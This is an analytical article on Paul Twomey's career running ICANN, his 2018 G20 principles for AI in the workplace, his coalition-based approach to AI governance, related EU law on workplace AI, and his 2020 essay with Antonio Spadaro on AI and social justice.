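# Paul Twomey on AI at work, personal data and global digital governance

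## Twomey's career and the lessons drawn from running ICANN

Paul Twomey is an Australian policy executive and businessman who from 2003 to 2009 ran the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates domain names and internet addresses worldwide. After a career spent between governments and the internet's technical organisations, he has written about personal data, work and artificial intelligence, mostly through think tanks that advise governments. In 2018 he proposed a framework for AI in the workplace, meant for the G20, a forum of major economies. In 2020 he and the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro published an essay on AI and social justice. Since 2020 he and the economist Dennis Snower have also developed plans to give people control of the data that others hold about them.

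### Career and business interests

Twomey spent some years at the consultancy McKinsey, where he worked on the deregulation of Australian telecommunications. In 1994 he joined the Australian Trade Commission (Austrade), where he ran first strategy and then European operations. In 1997 the Australian government set up the National Office for the Information Economy (NOIE) and made Twomey its founding chief executive. The office drew up a national internet strategy with ministers, state governments and industry bodies. It also developed the self-regulation model for auDA, the organisation that manages Australia's .au names.

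That job led to ICANN. In 1998 the US government published a draft plan, known as the Green Paper, to hand the management of domain names to a new private body. Twomey recalled in APNIC's *AUSeries* (2020), an interview with the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific, that Australia formally replied that the idea was good but needed to be much more international and open to wider participation. By his account, a lot of the reply ended up in the final White Paper.

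Biographies disagree about what came next, but ICANN's own pages settle most of it. Twomey headed NOIE from 1997 to 2000, according to the appointment notice from ICANN (2003). Biographers who give 1998 as the start may be confusing this job with his post as the government's special adviser, which ICANN's history project dates to 1998–2000. He was the first chair of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, for three years ending in November 2002. On 27 March 2003 he became chief executive, the first person without US citizenship to hold the job. He left it on 30 June 2009, according to ICANN's *Paul Twomey, Senior President*, but stayed six more months to help his successor, which is why some biographies have him at ICANN until 2010.

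Twomey later became a distinguished fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and served on the Global Commission on Internet Governance under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt. ICANN's *Paul Twomey Biography* adds that he has co-chaired the digitisation groups of the Think20 (T20), the network of think tanks that advises the G20, and sits on the AI ethics advisory panel of SAP, the German business software company.

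He also has commercial interests. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Paul Twomey* lists the consultancy Argo Pacific, which he founded in 2000, and four companies he co-founded, Leagle, STASH, Voy Robotics and Biosecurity Systems. STASH is the most relevant here because it sells products for securing and governing data. Laws that made companies guard personal data more closely, or account for who has access to it, would probably enlarge the market for such products. Twomey may not have run the firm himself, since Constellation Research's *Janine Darling* lists Darling as its founder and chief executive. Readers of his data proposals should know about this interest, though it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong or that he wrote them with STASH in mind.

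### What ICANN does, and what governments do there

Computers on the internet find each other by number, so when someone types a web address, their computer has to look up the matching number. The lookup starts at the "root", a master list of which servers are responsible for each ending, such as .org or .au. The servers for .org point to the server for the site, and that server returns the number. A web address leads to the same place in Lagos and Lima because lookups in both cities start from the same root.

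ICANN coordinates what goes into that list. It also passes blocks of numbers to five regional registries, which distribute them to network operators. Engineers in a separate organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force, write the technical standards. ICANN does not operate the internet and has no say over what people publish on it, although The New York Times once called Twomey "the Chief Operating Officer of the Internet".

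Companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in ICANN's rule-making alongside governments, an arrangement called multistakeholder governance. Governments advise the board on public policy through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which Twomey chaired. The board must either accept the committee's formal advice or explain why it will not and try to find a solution with the governments. If that fails, the board can still reject the advice.

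### How the G20 and the T20 work

The G20 manages no technical resource and has no power to make law. It began as a yearly meeting of finance ministers and grew into a leaders' summit in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A different member chairs it each year and sets the agenda. Finance ministries and central banks prepare one part of the summit. "Sherpas", the leaders' personal representatives, handle the rest and oversee working groups on subjects such as employment and the digital economy. The year ends with a declaration that commits the members politically but not legally.

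Think tanks have fed ideas into this process through the T20 since 2012. Researchers from several countries draft a policy brief, usually in a task force on one subject. The T20's organisers then condense the recommendations into a communiqué and give it to the host government. According to the Center for Advocacy and Global Growth, the South African deputy minister Alvin Botes received it in 2025. Ideas may also reach governments informally, through an author who knows their country's official in a working group or a task force chair who talks to the host's sherpa. With luck, a sentence from the brief makes it into a working group's text, then a ministers' statement, then the leaders' declaration.

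Most briefs have no visible effect. Berger, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Proposals to Make the T20 a More Impactful, Effective, and Continuous Think Tank Process*, wrote as long-standing participants that the effect of briefs on the G20 was "often rather limited". They attribute much of this to timing. A working group can usually absorb new ideas at its first or second meeting, but briefs tend to come out all at once shortly before the summit, when the groups have finished. The T20 also produces a great many briefs, with 461 published between 2018 and 2021. Each new host more or less starts again, so nobody is responsible for promoting the previous year's recommendations.

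Some influence may go unrecorded. T20 Argentina's *T20 Africa, G20 and Africa* reports finding little information about what the think tanks behind it had achieved as a group, and proposes that the group start tracking every recommendation. Influence is also easy to overestimate. Officials whose declaration resembles a brief may have read the brief, or they may have taken the same idea from the OECD or from one another.

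The route became narrower in 2026, when the United States held the presidency. Daily Dispatch's *US eyes back to basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency* (2025) reported a plan to keep the leaders' summit and the finance track and drop the other working groups. US think tanks went ahead with an informal version of the network, as Brookings' *Informal T20* describes. Proposals on AI at work or personal data do not obviously belong to finance ministries, so losing the other working groups removes their most natural way in.

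### What Twomey takes from ICANN

In March 2004 Twomey had half an hour with Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General. The UN was in the middle of its World Summit on the Information Society, and many governments believed that controlling the internet was their job. Twomey told APNIC that he brought three maps to the meeting. The first showed political borders, the world as foreign ministries see it. The second showed submarine and telecommunications cables, the world of the big carriers and their regulators. The third showed the internet's networks and had no borders. Twomey told Annan that the challenge was to make the map of networks work with the map of states. By Twomey's account, Annan afterwards said repeatedly that the UN should not take over from the technical bodies.

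The maps were based on a division of the internet into layers. Governments have long funded and regulated transit, the cables and carriers, and have always worried about content and applications. Twomey places the protocol layer between the two and calls it a global commons. ICANN's only concern was to keep anyone from breaking it. In his account, ICANN could work with governments that disagreed about nearly everything else because it asked them to agree on so little.

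In *Rethinking Multilateralism Through Multi-Stakeholder Governance*, a United Nations University interview recorded in January 2025, Twomey draws a more general lesson from his time at ICANN. He discusses how governments set goals and build consensus while business, scientists, technical experts and civil society help carry them out. This gives governments a bigger role than they have at ICANN, where their role is advisory. The university's summary of the interview doesn't mention AI, so applying this model to AI is an inference, though a fairly natural one given Twomey's other work.

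Twomey has also spoken directly about AI policy, on a May 2020 panel about how the G20 could put into practice the non-binding AI Principles it had adopted the year before. Mary Carol Madigan of SAP warned that without international standards, the companies under the lightest regulation would gain an advantage. Saudi Gazette's *G20 vital in implementing, coordinating data use and AI policy* (2020) reported that Twomey agreed and said policies "need to be done in a connected way, instead of country by country". This is one sentence in a news story, so it should not carry much weight. It leaves unclear how closely connected the policies should be and what should happen to a country that stays out.

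Six years later, Twomey had a fuller but less ambitious answer. In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, Snower and Twomey (2026) call global coordination infeasible and national regulation insufficient, and recommend coalitions of countries as a second-best solution. Members would share standards and coordinate enforcement through trade rules, monitoring and, as the harshest measure, sanctions. The two presented the idea in April 2026 at the Global Solutions Initiative's webinar *Coalition-Based AI Governance for Middle Powers*, arguing that countries outside the superpowers should use the influence they already have rather than wait for a consensus that may never come. Policy would still be connected, but only among countries that chose to join. The sanctions are a departure from ICANN, which has never needed trade penalties to keep countries on the same root.

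Events in 2026 mostly support the pessimism about worldwide agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes governments, companies, academics and civil society all taking part, as supporters of multistakeholder governance would want. But the US government rejects the dialogue, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). In September the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release. This is at least the beginning of a coalition, but the call has no enforcement behind it, and the Snower and Twomey plan depends on enforcement.

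### Can ICANN be a model for AI?

None of these statements proposes an ICANN for AI, and Twomey's own layers suggest why one would be hard to build. Most of what worries people about AI, such as its effects on jobs, privacy or public debate, belongs to the layer of content and applications, which ICANN stayed out of.

ICANN also has a source of authority that AI governance lacks. People have set up rival roots, but a name registered in one works only for those who consult that root. Companies and governments therefore stay with the common root even when they lose an argument at ICANN. AI developers compete to have the better model and do not need a shared one, and a model runs just as well if its developer ignores every international body. Mark Datysgeld made a similar point in the comments on *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, a list of questions that Chris McElroy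 posted in February 2026 on CircleID, a site for internet infrastructure specialists. Datysgeld wrote that anyone who dislikes a policy can copy an openly released model, retrain it and run it independently. He thought that computing power, distribution platforms or compliance rules might serve as chokepoints, but doubted that they would be binding enough.

He is convincing about models that are already public. Frontier models are different because, as Komaitis (2026) points out in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, a few companies control most of the computing power, capital and expertise. Those companies and the governments that can regulate them do have leverage, and neither group has much reason to give it away.

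Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and a former chair of an ICANN users' group, answered McElroy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He attributed ICANN's success to unusually good conditions. The US government wanted to spin off the administration of key internet resources. Names had to be unique, which made it possible to charge for them, and the fees paid for ICANN and for open participation in it. People then aspired to "one world, one Internet", whereas Mok doubts that any sane person wants one AI for the whole world. Many countries regard an AI of their own as protection for their autonomy and language. Mok would keep the internet's bottom-up decision-making and power sharing, which he finds missing from AI governance altogether.

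Sophia Bekele's reply in CircleID, *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, takes Mok to be recommending ICANN as a template. Her better evidence comes from applicants who challenged ICANN and won. Her company, DotConnectAfrica, had applied to run the .africa ending, and an independent review found that ICANN's board had violated its own bylaws. The company still could not get its evidence of staff misconduct heard at a trial. Another applicant won its review and was awarded $235,000 in fees, but its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp remained denied. Bekele is a party to the .africa dispute, and her account is partisan. Even so, the cases expose a gap in the formula of governments setting goals and others helping to carry them out, because it doesn't specify what participants can do when the institution treats them wrongly.

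Mok and Bekele turned out to agree on the main question. Mok replied in the comments that he had meant the opposite, that ICANN cannot be a model for AI. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which Mok had called it a "potential model", and accepted that Mok's view might have changed. They still disagree about civil society. Mok thinks ICANN at least included it from the beginning, while Bekele thinks ICANN shut it out when it mattered.

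The response to the Morris worm may be a better precedent. Komaitis recounts that after the worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams formed in many countries and sectors, but no world security authority emerged. From 1990, a forum called FIRST let the teams exchange what they learned. Komaitis wants national AI safety and evaluation institutes to develop in the same way, testing models locally with methods that others can reproduce. This approach needs no single root, so it fits AI better than ICANN does. It does need access to the models, which developers control. Governments would have to negotiate access or require it by law, and here too a coalition with some economic weight would do better than a single country.

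Another objection is about whom multistakeholder governance serves. In *Global Internet governance*, Singh argues from a developing-country viewpoint that the United States and its corporate allies have been shaping the default regime and are wary of any challenge to it. ICANN's early history lends this some support. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The power to govern ourselves* (2024), people often spoke of "privatization" during ICANN's founding, but nobody used the word "multistakeholder".

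The Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment (GIDE), the policy network that Twomey and Snower co-chair, has responded to the charge that the model serves Silicon Valley. GIDE's *Empowering Digital Citizens* announces that members are working on a new "bottom-up narrative" about how the internet's technical coordination benefits ordinary people in developing economies. It very likely does benefit them, since a shopkeeper in Nairobi needs web addresses to work as much as Google does. But critics like Singh object to who makes the rules, and showing that everyone benefits does not answer that objection. The argument also depends on having a common technical system to coordinate, so it would not apply to AI even if it persuaded the critics. GIDE's work on AI in the Global South starts instead with rights, as its Latin American and African chapters study what digital rights citizens should have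 as the technology spreads.

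## The 2018 proposal for G20 rules on AI in the workplace

In 2018 Twomey proposed fourteen principles for how employers should collect data about workers and use AI to make decisions about them. He set them out in *Building on the Hamburg Statement and The G20 Roadmap For Digitalization*, a brief he wrote for the T20 during Argentina's G20 presidency. CIGI also published the brief, as *Toward a G20 framework for artificial intelligence in the workplace*, and Germany's Kiel Institute for the World Economy issued it as a discussion paper.

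Twomey starts from the G20's 2017 summit in Hamburg, where leaders called digital technology a driving force of growth and promised to "promote decent work opportunities" while labour markets changed. Their digital ministers warned the same year that people might be slow to take up technology they did not trust. Twomey concludes that protecting workers would make introducing AI "smoother and more socially acceptable". This argument is a sensible way to address governments that want growth, but it is a weak basis for rights. If a surveillance system raised output and workers put up with it, concern about uptake would be no reason to remove it. Twomey gives a better argument for removing it in the appendix, where he writes that AI should not diminish people's ability to direct their own working lives.

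Twomey uses "AI" to mean "automated decision-making informed by complex algorithms and machine learning capabilities". This covers software that ranks job applicants, sets shifts or picks people for dismissal. It is a poorer fit for a chatbot that an employee uses to draft letters, because the chatbot makes no decisions about people.

### Collecting data about workers

Seven of the principles concern data. Employees, contractors and job applicants should know what information an employer collects about them, why, and from which sources. They should be able to see that information and correct or erase errors. Employers should tell them when data has been used in a decision about their career, and let them challenge the data and the reasoning. Employers should anonymise data where they can, so that only the worker and the relevant manager see anything that identifies a person.

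Proportionality means collecting no more than the purpose requires. Twomey quotes a formula, "only the right data for the right purposes", which also covers who may use the data and for how long. A delivery company that needs to know where its vans are could track the vans during shifts but not the drivers' phones at weekends. But the employer picks the purpose, and one that wants to "improve performance" can justify collecting almost anything. Someone outside the company would therefore have to judge whether the purpose is acceptable, and Twomey does not say who.

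The limit on monitoring has a similar gap. Twomey accepts some monitoring as a side effect of protecting health and safety or running an organisation efficiently, but says "continuous general monitoring" should not be the primary intent of workplace technology. Intent is hard to prove, since an employer could log every keystroke for cybersecurity and use the same log to watch staff. A rule on what employers may do with the log, whatever their reason for keeping it, would be easier to enforce.

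Under the "many eyes" principle, employers would open their data sources to review by many people, including workers who know the job. For example, a warehouse system might rate some workers as slow because their scanners lose the signal in the cold store. The workers would know this, but a manager would see only the low scores. This is probably the most practical idea in the brief, because it uses knowledge that employers lack and costs them little. It is in tension with the rule that only the worker and the manager may see identifiable records, but reviewers could avoid this by checking how the system defines and gathers its data instead of reading colleagues' files. They could do much less about a tool bought from a vendor, because the employer has probably never seen its training data.

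### Keeping AI under human control

The other seven principles concern AI itself. Five of their headings, from fairness to accountability, closely follow the list in *The Future Computed*, a Microsoft book that Twomey cites. Much of the guidance under them is familiar. Companies should test systems exhaustively, obey privacy law and report data breaches quickly. Twomey adds that every country should have access to AI, and that workers and society should share the wealth it creates, though he proposes no tax or other way to do this. Developers should review a system's likely effects on people, and employers should plan for the jobs it will change. Governments should support workers whose jobs disappear.

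Twomey is stricter about human control, which he says "should be mandatory and be testable by regulators". Companies often promise that a person makes the final decision, but this means little if a manager approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon. Twomey does not describe a test, but a regulator could check how often managers overrule the system, or insert some plainly bad recommendations and count how many are approved.

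People who are rejected, passed over or dismissed with the help of an AI system should also have a right to an explanation and to an appeal decided by a human. These rights depend on each other, because an applicant who learns only that their score was too low has no basis for an appeal, and an explanation is of little use if nobody can change the decision.

Finally, AI "must maintain the legal status of tools", with people and companies in control of those tools and responsible for them. This rules out legal personhood for AI systems, which the European Parliament had suggested for advanced robots in 2017. Twomey takes his reasoning from Lorena Jaume-Palasí and Matthias Spielkamp, who argue that algorithms produce only statements of probability. The people who design, train and use the algorithms turn these into decisions, so a company cannot blame its software. The rule does not settle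 which person should answer for a mistake. When a hiring tool goes wrong, the developer can blame the employer's settings, and the employer can blame the developer's training data. Keeping people in control is also becoming harder than holding them responsible, because AI agents now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step.

### Algorithmic verifiability and the commuting example

Twomey proposes algorithmic verifiability, which would require a company to disclose enough for outsiders to assess what its algorithm does, without publishing the code. This is a compromise between companies, which want to protect their trade secrets, and regulators and workers, who cannot challenge a system they know nothing about. He notes that the Global Commission on Internet Governance, of which he was a member, had already explored the idea. Without this much openness, he argues, nobody can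 make sure that companies obey laws on labour, competition, privacy, safety and liability. Accident investigators would be able to see how the system and its data had led to an accident.

One of Twomey's examples shows how such a check could work. A company wants employees who will stay, so its hiring tool favours applicants who live nearby. Twomey objects that this discriminates against poorer applicants, who depend on cheaper housing and public transport. He gives no numbers, but in an invented case, 50 richer and 50 poorer people apply, and the tool selects everyone who lives within 10 km. If 40 of the richer applicants and 10 of the poorer ones live that close, the selection rates are 80% and 20%.

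The code need not mention income. A rich and a poor applicant who both live 8 km away both get through, so the tool meets Twomey's requirement that a system make the same recommendations for people with similar characteristics. But it still rejects four in five of the poorer applicants, which is why he separately requires employers to test for bias by income, race, gender, age and other characteristics. An auditor could find the disparity using only the applicants' incomes and the tool's choices, then trace it to distance by submitting made-up applications that differed only in the address.

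Correcting the bias is harder than finding it. If the employer raised the limit to 20 km for poorer applicants only, the selection rates would move closer together, but a richer applicant living 15 km away would lose out to an otherwise identical poorer one. Ignoring distance for everyone avoids this conflict, but it discards useful information if people who live nearby really do stay longer. Twomey does not say how large a disparity is acceptable, or what business reason would excuse it. The test also requires information on applicants' incomes, which an employer following the proportionality principle would not normally collect.

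### Flawed data, outliers and "algorithmic Benthamism"

In the appendix, Twomey writes that AI can go wrong because programmers write their own assumptions into the code or because the data misrepresent the world. He thinks commentators have concentrated on bias and that the quality of the data matters more. His example is American local governments' use of algorithms to screen reports of children at risk. Erin Dalton, an official in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, explained that the records reflect who gets reported rather than who abuses children. Black children are "over-surveilled", so even a perfectly written program would learn from distorted data. Twomey still thinks such algorithms can be more objective than staff who make these decisions under stress, provided outsiders scrutinise the algorithms.

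Even with good data, a prediction that is right about most people will be wrong about some. Twomey mentions older employees who look slow on a measure of output per hour because it misses their experience, and people who want to change career, whom a recruitment system might mark down for lacking the usual background. Human recruiters make these mistakes too, but they do not all make the same ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten employers each have a 50% chance of rejecting a good but unusual candidate. The chance that all ten reject the candidate is about 0.1% if they judge independently, but 50% if they all rely on the same tool. Twomey makes this point without numbers when he warns of narrow algorithms that "reinforce each other inside and beyond the enterprise".

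He calls the result "algorithmic Benthamism", after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged actions by the total happiness they produced. He fears that systems which serve the majority well will leave a minority with fewer opportunities and less autonomy. The label is a little unfair to Bentham, because he would have counted the unhappiness of the rejected candidates, while a hiring tool measures only what the employer wants.

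The warning does support another of Twomey's claims, that principles for AI must express the community's interests as well as individuals' rights. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't detect a pattern of discrimination without comparing many. Twomey argues that the community's interest in preventing discrimination may therefore have to override a company's intellectual property, at least to the extent that the company must disclose its algorithm's purpose, inputs and outputs.

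### The job forecasts

Twomey thought the G20 should act quickly because he expected AI to disrupt many jobs soon. He cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation within 20 years. As a middle view, he quoted a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report, whose scenarios for the share of work activities that automation might displace by 2030 ranged from almost zero to a third, with a midpoint of 15%. The report estimated that 75 million to 375 million workers, or 3% to 14% of the global workforce, would need to change occupation.

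He also repeated a claim from the consultancy KPMG that digital technology could replace 130 million knowledge workers, "or 47 per cent of total US employment", by 2025. These figures cannot both be for the United States, where about 150 million people had jobs at the time. Job losses did not come close to that scale by the end of 2025.

More recent figures are smaller. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. This shortfall is about 1% of US employment, and the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, and their 20-year period runs until about 2033, so the shortfall does not refute them. The International Labour Organization also estimated exposure, putting 6.5%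 of jobs in the G7 countries at high exposure to generative AI and expecting a further 28% to change, according to the G7's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* (2025).

The American researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Twomey's proposals would have employers retrain their staff and plan for disruption, which helps people who already have jobs but does little for graduates who cannot find a first one. Rights for job applicants do not help these graduates either when there are no vacancies.

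### What the G20 adopted

Twomey suggested two compatible ways for the G20 to adopt the rules. T20 researchers and officials could prepare a document for the G20's Digital Economy Task Force, which was to meet on 21 and 22 August 2018. Ministers could also set up a group of employers, unions, AI developers, consumer organisations and others to work out the details, including monitoring and compliance procedures. The group would report in 2019, during Japan's presidency. This arrangement resembles the multistakeholder governance that Twomey knew from ICANN, except that governments would have kept the final decision.

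Neither route led to a workplace framework. In June 2019 the G20's trade and digital economy ministers, meeting in Japan, endorsed general AI principles. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* describes these as non-binding and drawn from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted a month earlier. The wording is cautious even for a non-binding text, as the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles for trustworthy AI in the first section but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments in the second. The first section lists labour rights among the values that AI should respect, and the second includes advice on helping workers through changes in the labour market. Neither section limits the monitoring of employees or gives them a part in reviewing data.

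Posada (2020) argues in *The Future of Work Is Here* that ethical frameworks cannot guarantee workers' rights because they lack enforcement and do not represent everyone affected. This is a fair criticism of what the G20 adopted. It applies less to Twomey's second route, which included unions and at least promised compliance procedures. Posada's other complaint, that debates about AI at work ignore the human labour needed to make AI, applies to both. Twomey's principles protect workers whom AI helps to manage, but he does not discuss the people who label its training data.

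### Current law on AI at work

Several of the protections Twomey wanted now exist in law, mostly in Europe. He drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and on lists of principles from companies and unions, so the resemblance may come from shared sources and is not evidence that he influenced the legislators.

The EU's AI Act treats software for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. Employers that use such software will have to assign competent people with real authority to oversee it. They must also keep logs for at least six months, ensure that any input data they control is representative, and tell workers and their representatives before using the software, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These duties come close to Twomey's position on human control and the right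 to know, but they fall short of "many eyes" because workers get no right to inspect the system's data. Some national laws go further, and the European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that the Act leaves existing duties to consult workers in place.

Employers do not have to comply with these rules until 2 December 2027, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of that update.

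The rules will also exempt a system already on the market in December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Public authorities get no such exemption but have until August 2030 to comply. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell early and to describe later updates as minor.

The amendment eases one problem with Twomey's bias test by allowing developers and employers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, under strict safeguards and only when other data would not be enough. The tool in the commuting example might still be lawful unless it also disadvantaged a protected group, because EU equality law on employment covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability but not income.

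Since February 2025 the EU has banned employers from using AI to recognise workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than Twomey's principle on monitoring but firmer, since a regulator need not prove what the employer intended. The Commission's guidelines permit emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach human resources or affect the worker's career. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees this as a gap. Its *EU AI Act Explainer Pt. 4 AI at Work* (2025) warns that employers could make such training compulsory and learn from the training company who had taken part.

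The right to an explanation has become much clearer. In 2018 Twomey wrote only that the GDPR "seems to infer" one. The EU Court of Justice confirmed it in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Twomey's idea of algorithmic verifiability would also avoid publishing the code, but it would let outsiders look for patterns across many decisions rather than help one person understand a single decision.

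The GDPR right applies to solely automated decisions, including those in hiring and credit. The AI Act adds a right for decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that this second right matters only where the first does not apply. The second right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, took effect in August 2026 because it is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so employers could argue that they have nothing to explain until then.

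The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is closer to Twomey's proposal, but it covers only people who find work through platforms such as delivery apps. It prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

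Outside the EU there is less binding law and more guidance. The G7 compendium is a non-binding collection of what governments reported doing on many of the topics Twomey covers, including privacy, transparency and consultation with workers. French companies, for example, must consult employee representatives before introducing technology that could significantly affect working conditions. The British government has proposed consultation and negotiation over workplace surveillance. The United States, by contrast, reported its commitment to avoiding "overly burdensome AI regulation". A G20 workplace framework would have to reconcile these differences and gain the support of China, India and the other members outside the G7.

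## The 2020 essay with Antonio Spadaro on AI and social justice

Twomey has also written about data and AI for Catholic readers in *La Civiltà Cattolica*, a Jesuit journal in Rome. He and Michael Kelly published an article on big data there in 2018. He later wrote an essay on AI and social justice, *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia sociale* (2020), with Antonio Spadaro, the journal's editor at the time. The journal also published an English edition. Much of the essay's analysis comes from Twomey's G20 brief, in which he wanted governments to make rules for employers. In the essay, he and Spadaro instead want the Church to reach the people who build AI.

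### A wider definition of the poor

The 2018 article, *I big data e le sfide etiche*, came out as the GDPR took effect and soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Kelly and Twomey argue that the poor of this century include both people without money and "the ignorant, the naive and the exploited" in a world that depends on data.

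Companies can usually point out that users accepted their terms. Kelly and Twomey say this is true but incomplete, because companies do not say plainly that they will sell the data, directly or indirectly, to advertisers and data brokers. Buyers normally use a price to judge what something is worth, but people who exchange their data for a "free" service see no price, so they cannot judge whether the exchange is good. Kelly and Twomey expected the next billion internet users to come from developing countries and to be largely religious, which gave the Church a particular reason to care.

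The definition rightly treats a lack of knowledge as a form of poverty, but it groups together people with very different problems. A well-paid surgeon who never reads privacy terms is naive in this sense, and clearer information would help. A mother who claims benefits may know exactly what the agency does with her records but hand them over because she needs the money, so explaining the terms to her wouldn't help. Spadaro and Twomey repeat the definition in 2020, though most of the people they worry about are in the mother's position.

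### The argument of the essay

Spadaro and Twomey call the search for machine-learning data greedy and secretive, and think it can lead companies to manipulate and exploit the poor. Systems built for separate purposes may also interact in unpredictable ways and together keep poor people under surveillance. But Spadaro and Twomey expect AI to prevent medical errors, help farming and healthcare in developing countries and reduce waste, and they think well-written algorithms can be fairer than people.

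Twomey and Spadaro repeat most of the job forecasts in Twomey's brief. They also write that AI will affect the employment of billions of people over the coming decades. That is far more than McKinsey's highest estimate of how many workers would have to change occupation, so "billions" makes sense only if it includes everyone whose job changes in some way.

They then discuss bias and the people it harms most. They rely mainly on the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that automated systems discourage poor people from claiming benefits they need, and that predictive models classify them as bad investments and problem parents.

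In the most original part of the essay, Spadaro and Twomey call the owners of AI "arbiters of truth for consumers" because those owners choose which questions a system answers and control what its training data represents. For example, a welfare agency could use the same records to build a system that finds people who claim too much or one that finds people who never claim what they are owed. Either system could be accurate, but an agency that builds only the first will learn nothing about unclaimed benefits.

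They also predict that following an algorithm's advice will become so convenient that its predictions become self-fulfilling and its users turn into "zombies". Predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a music service puts a song at the top of a list, more people play it, and the plays seem to confirm the choice. But "zombies" is an exaggeration, since people often ignore recommendations. The argument about choosing the questions is stronger. It fits chatbots better than the search engines and news feeds of 2020, because a list of results at least shows users some alternatives.

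As in the brief, Spadaro and Twomey hold people accountable for what algorithms produce. They call it a "grave error" to think of AI as separate from the people who build it, supply its data and interpret its results. But they now concede that some deep learning systems are starting to test the limits of human responsibility. They cite the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* for this but don't say who should answer for a system that does something none of its makers intended.

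Finally, they welcome the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, and want governments to spread them and put them into practice. But they think AI depends mostly on the people who design systems, write code and process data. They estimate, without giving a source, that this "technical elite" numbers in the hundreds of thousands rather than the millions. They believe that bringing Christian ethics to these people is the most likely way to change AI for the better.

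### What "evangelizing AI" means

Spadaro and Twomey use the phrase to mean that Christians should bring the Gospel, and the Church's experience of ethics and social justice, to data scientists and software engineers. Part of the idea comes from Pope Francis, who urged Catholics to look at the world from the periphery, the position of people with little money or power. An engineer who did this with a benefits system would start with an applicant it wrongly rejects rather than the average case.

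The method comes from the sixteenth-century Jesuits, who tried to influence influential people. Spadaro and Twomey name no individual Jesuits, but a well-known example is Matteo Ricci, who learned classical Chinese and befriended scholars and officials of the Ming empire. Spadaro and Twomey describe the modern equivalent as "sharing discernment with data scientists". Discernment is the Jesuit practice of examining one's motives in prayer before making a decision.

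Looking from the periphery and befriending the elite are partly in tension. Spadaro and Twomey want engineers to think about the poor, but do not suggest that poor people should help to design or check the systems. Twomey's "many eyes" principle had given workers a part in reviewing data, and a similar role for benefit claimants would have included people from the periphery.

The essay contains no practical programme, though other Catholics were already trying something like one. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life signed a call for AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM and others (Vatican News, 2020). In *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, Green (2022) describes working with Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture council to gather Catholic technology leaders who want to develop AI ethically. Unlike a junior programmer, the people involved in these efforts have some say over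 what a company builds.

### What changed from the 2018 brief

The essay and Twomey's brief share whole passages. Both describe how AI helps to drive cars, decides who gets a car loan and determines whether a driver who breaks the rules should go to prison. Both contain the same long quotation from Eubanks and the same forecast that AI could raise labour productivity by up to 40%.

In 2018 Twomey wrote that AI further marginalises "the poor, the indigenous and the vulnerable". The 2020 essay reuses the sentence, but the Italian version has *indigenti* (destitute) instead of "the indigenous", and the English edition has "the needy". This looks like a translator's mistake. It removed Indigenous peoples from a sentence whose footnote cites research on discrimination in Canada.

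The larger change is that Spadaro and Twomey drop workers' rights and the means of enforcing them, including workers' right to see and correct their data, human review of decisions and tests by regulators. The worst omission is algorithmic verifiability. They complain that intellectual property law protects "black boxes" whose conclusions nobody can check, and Twomey had proposed a remedy for this two years earlier. A Catholic journal is not the place for a full regulatory plan, but the essay could have mentioned the remedy in a sentence.

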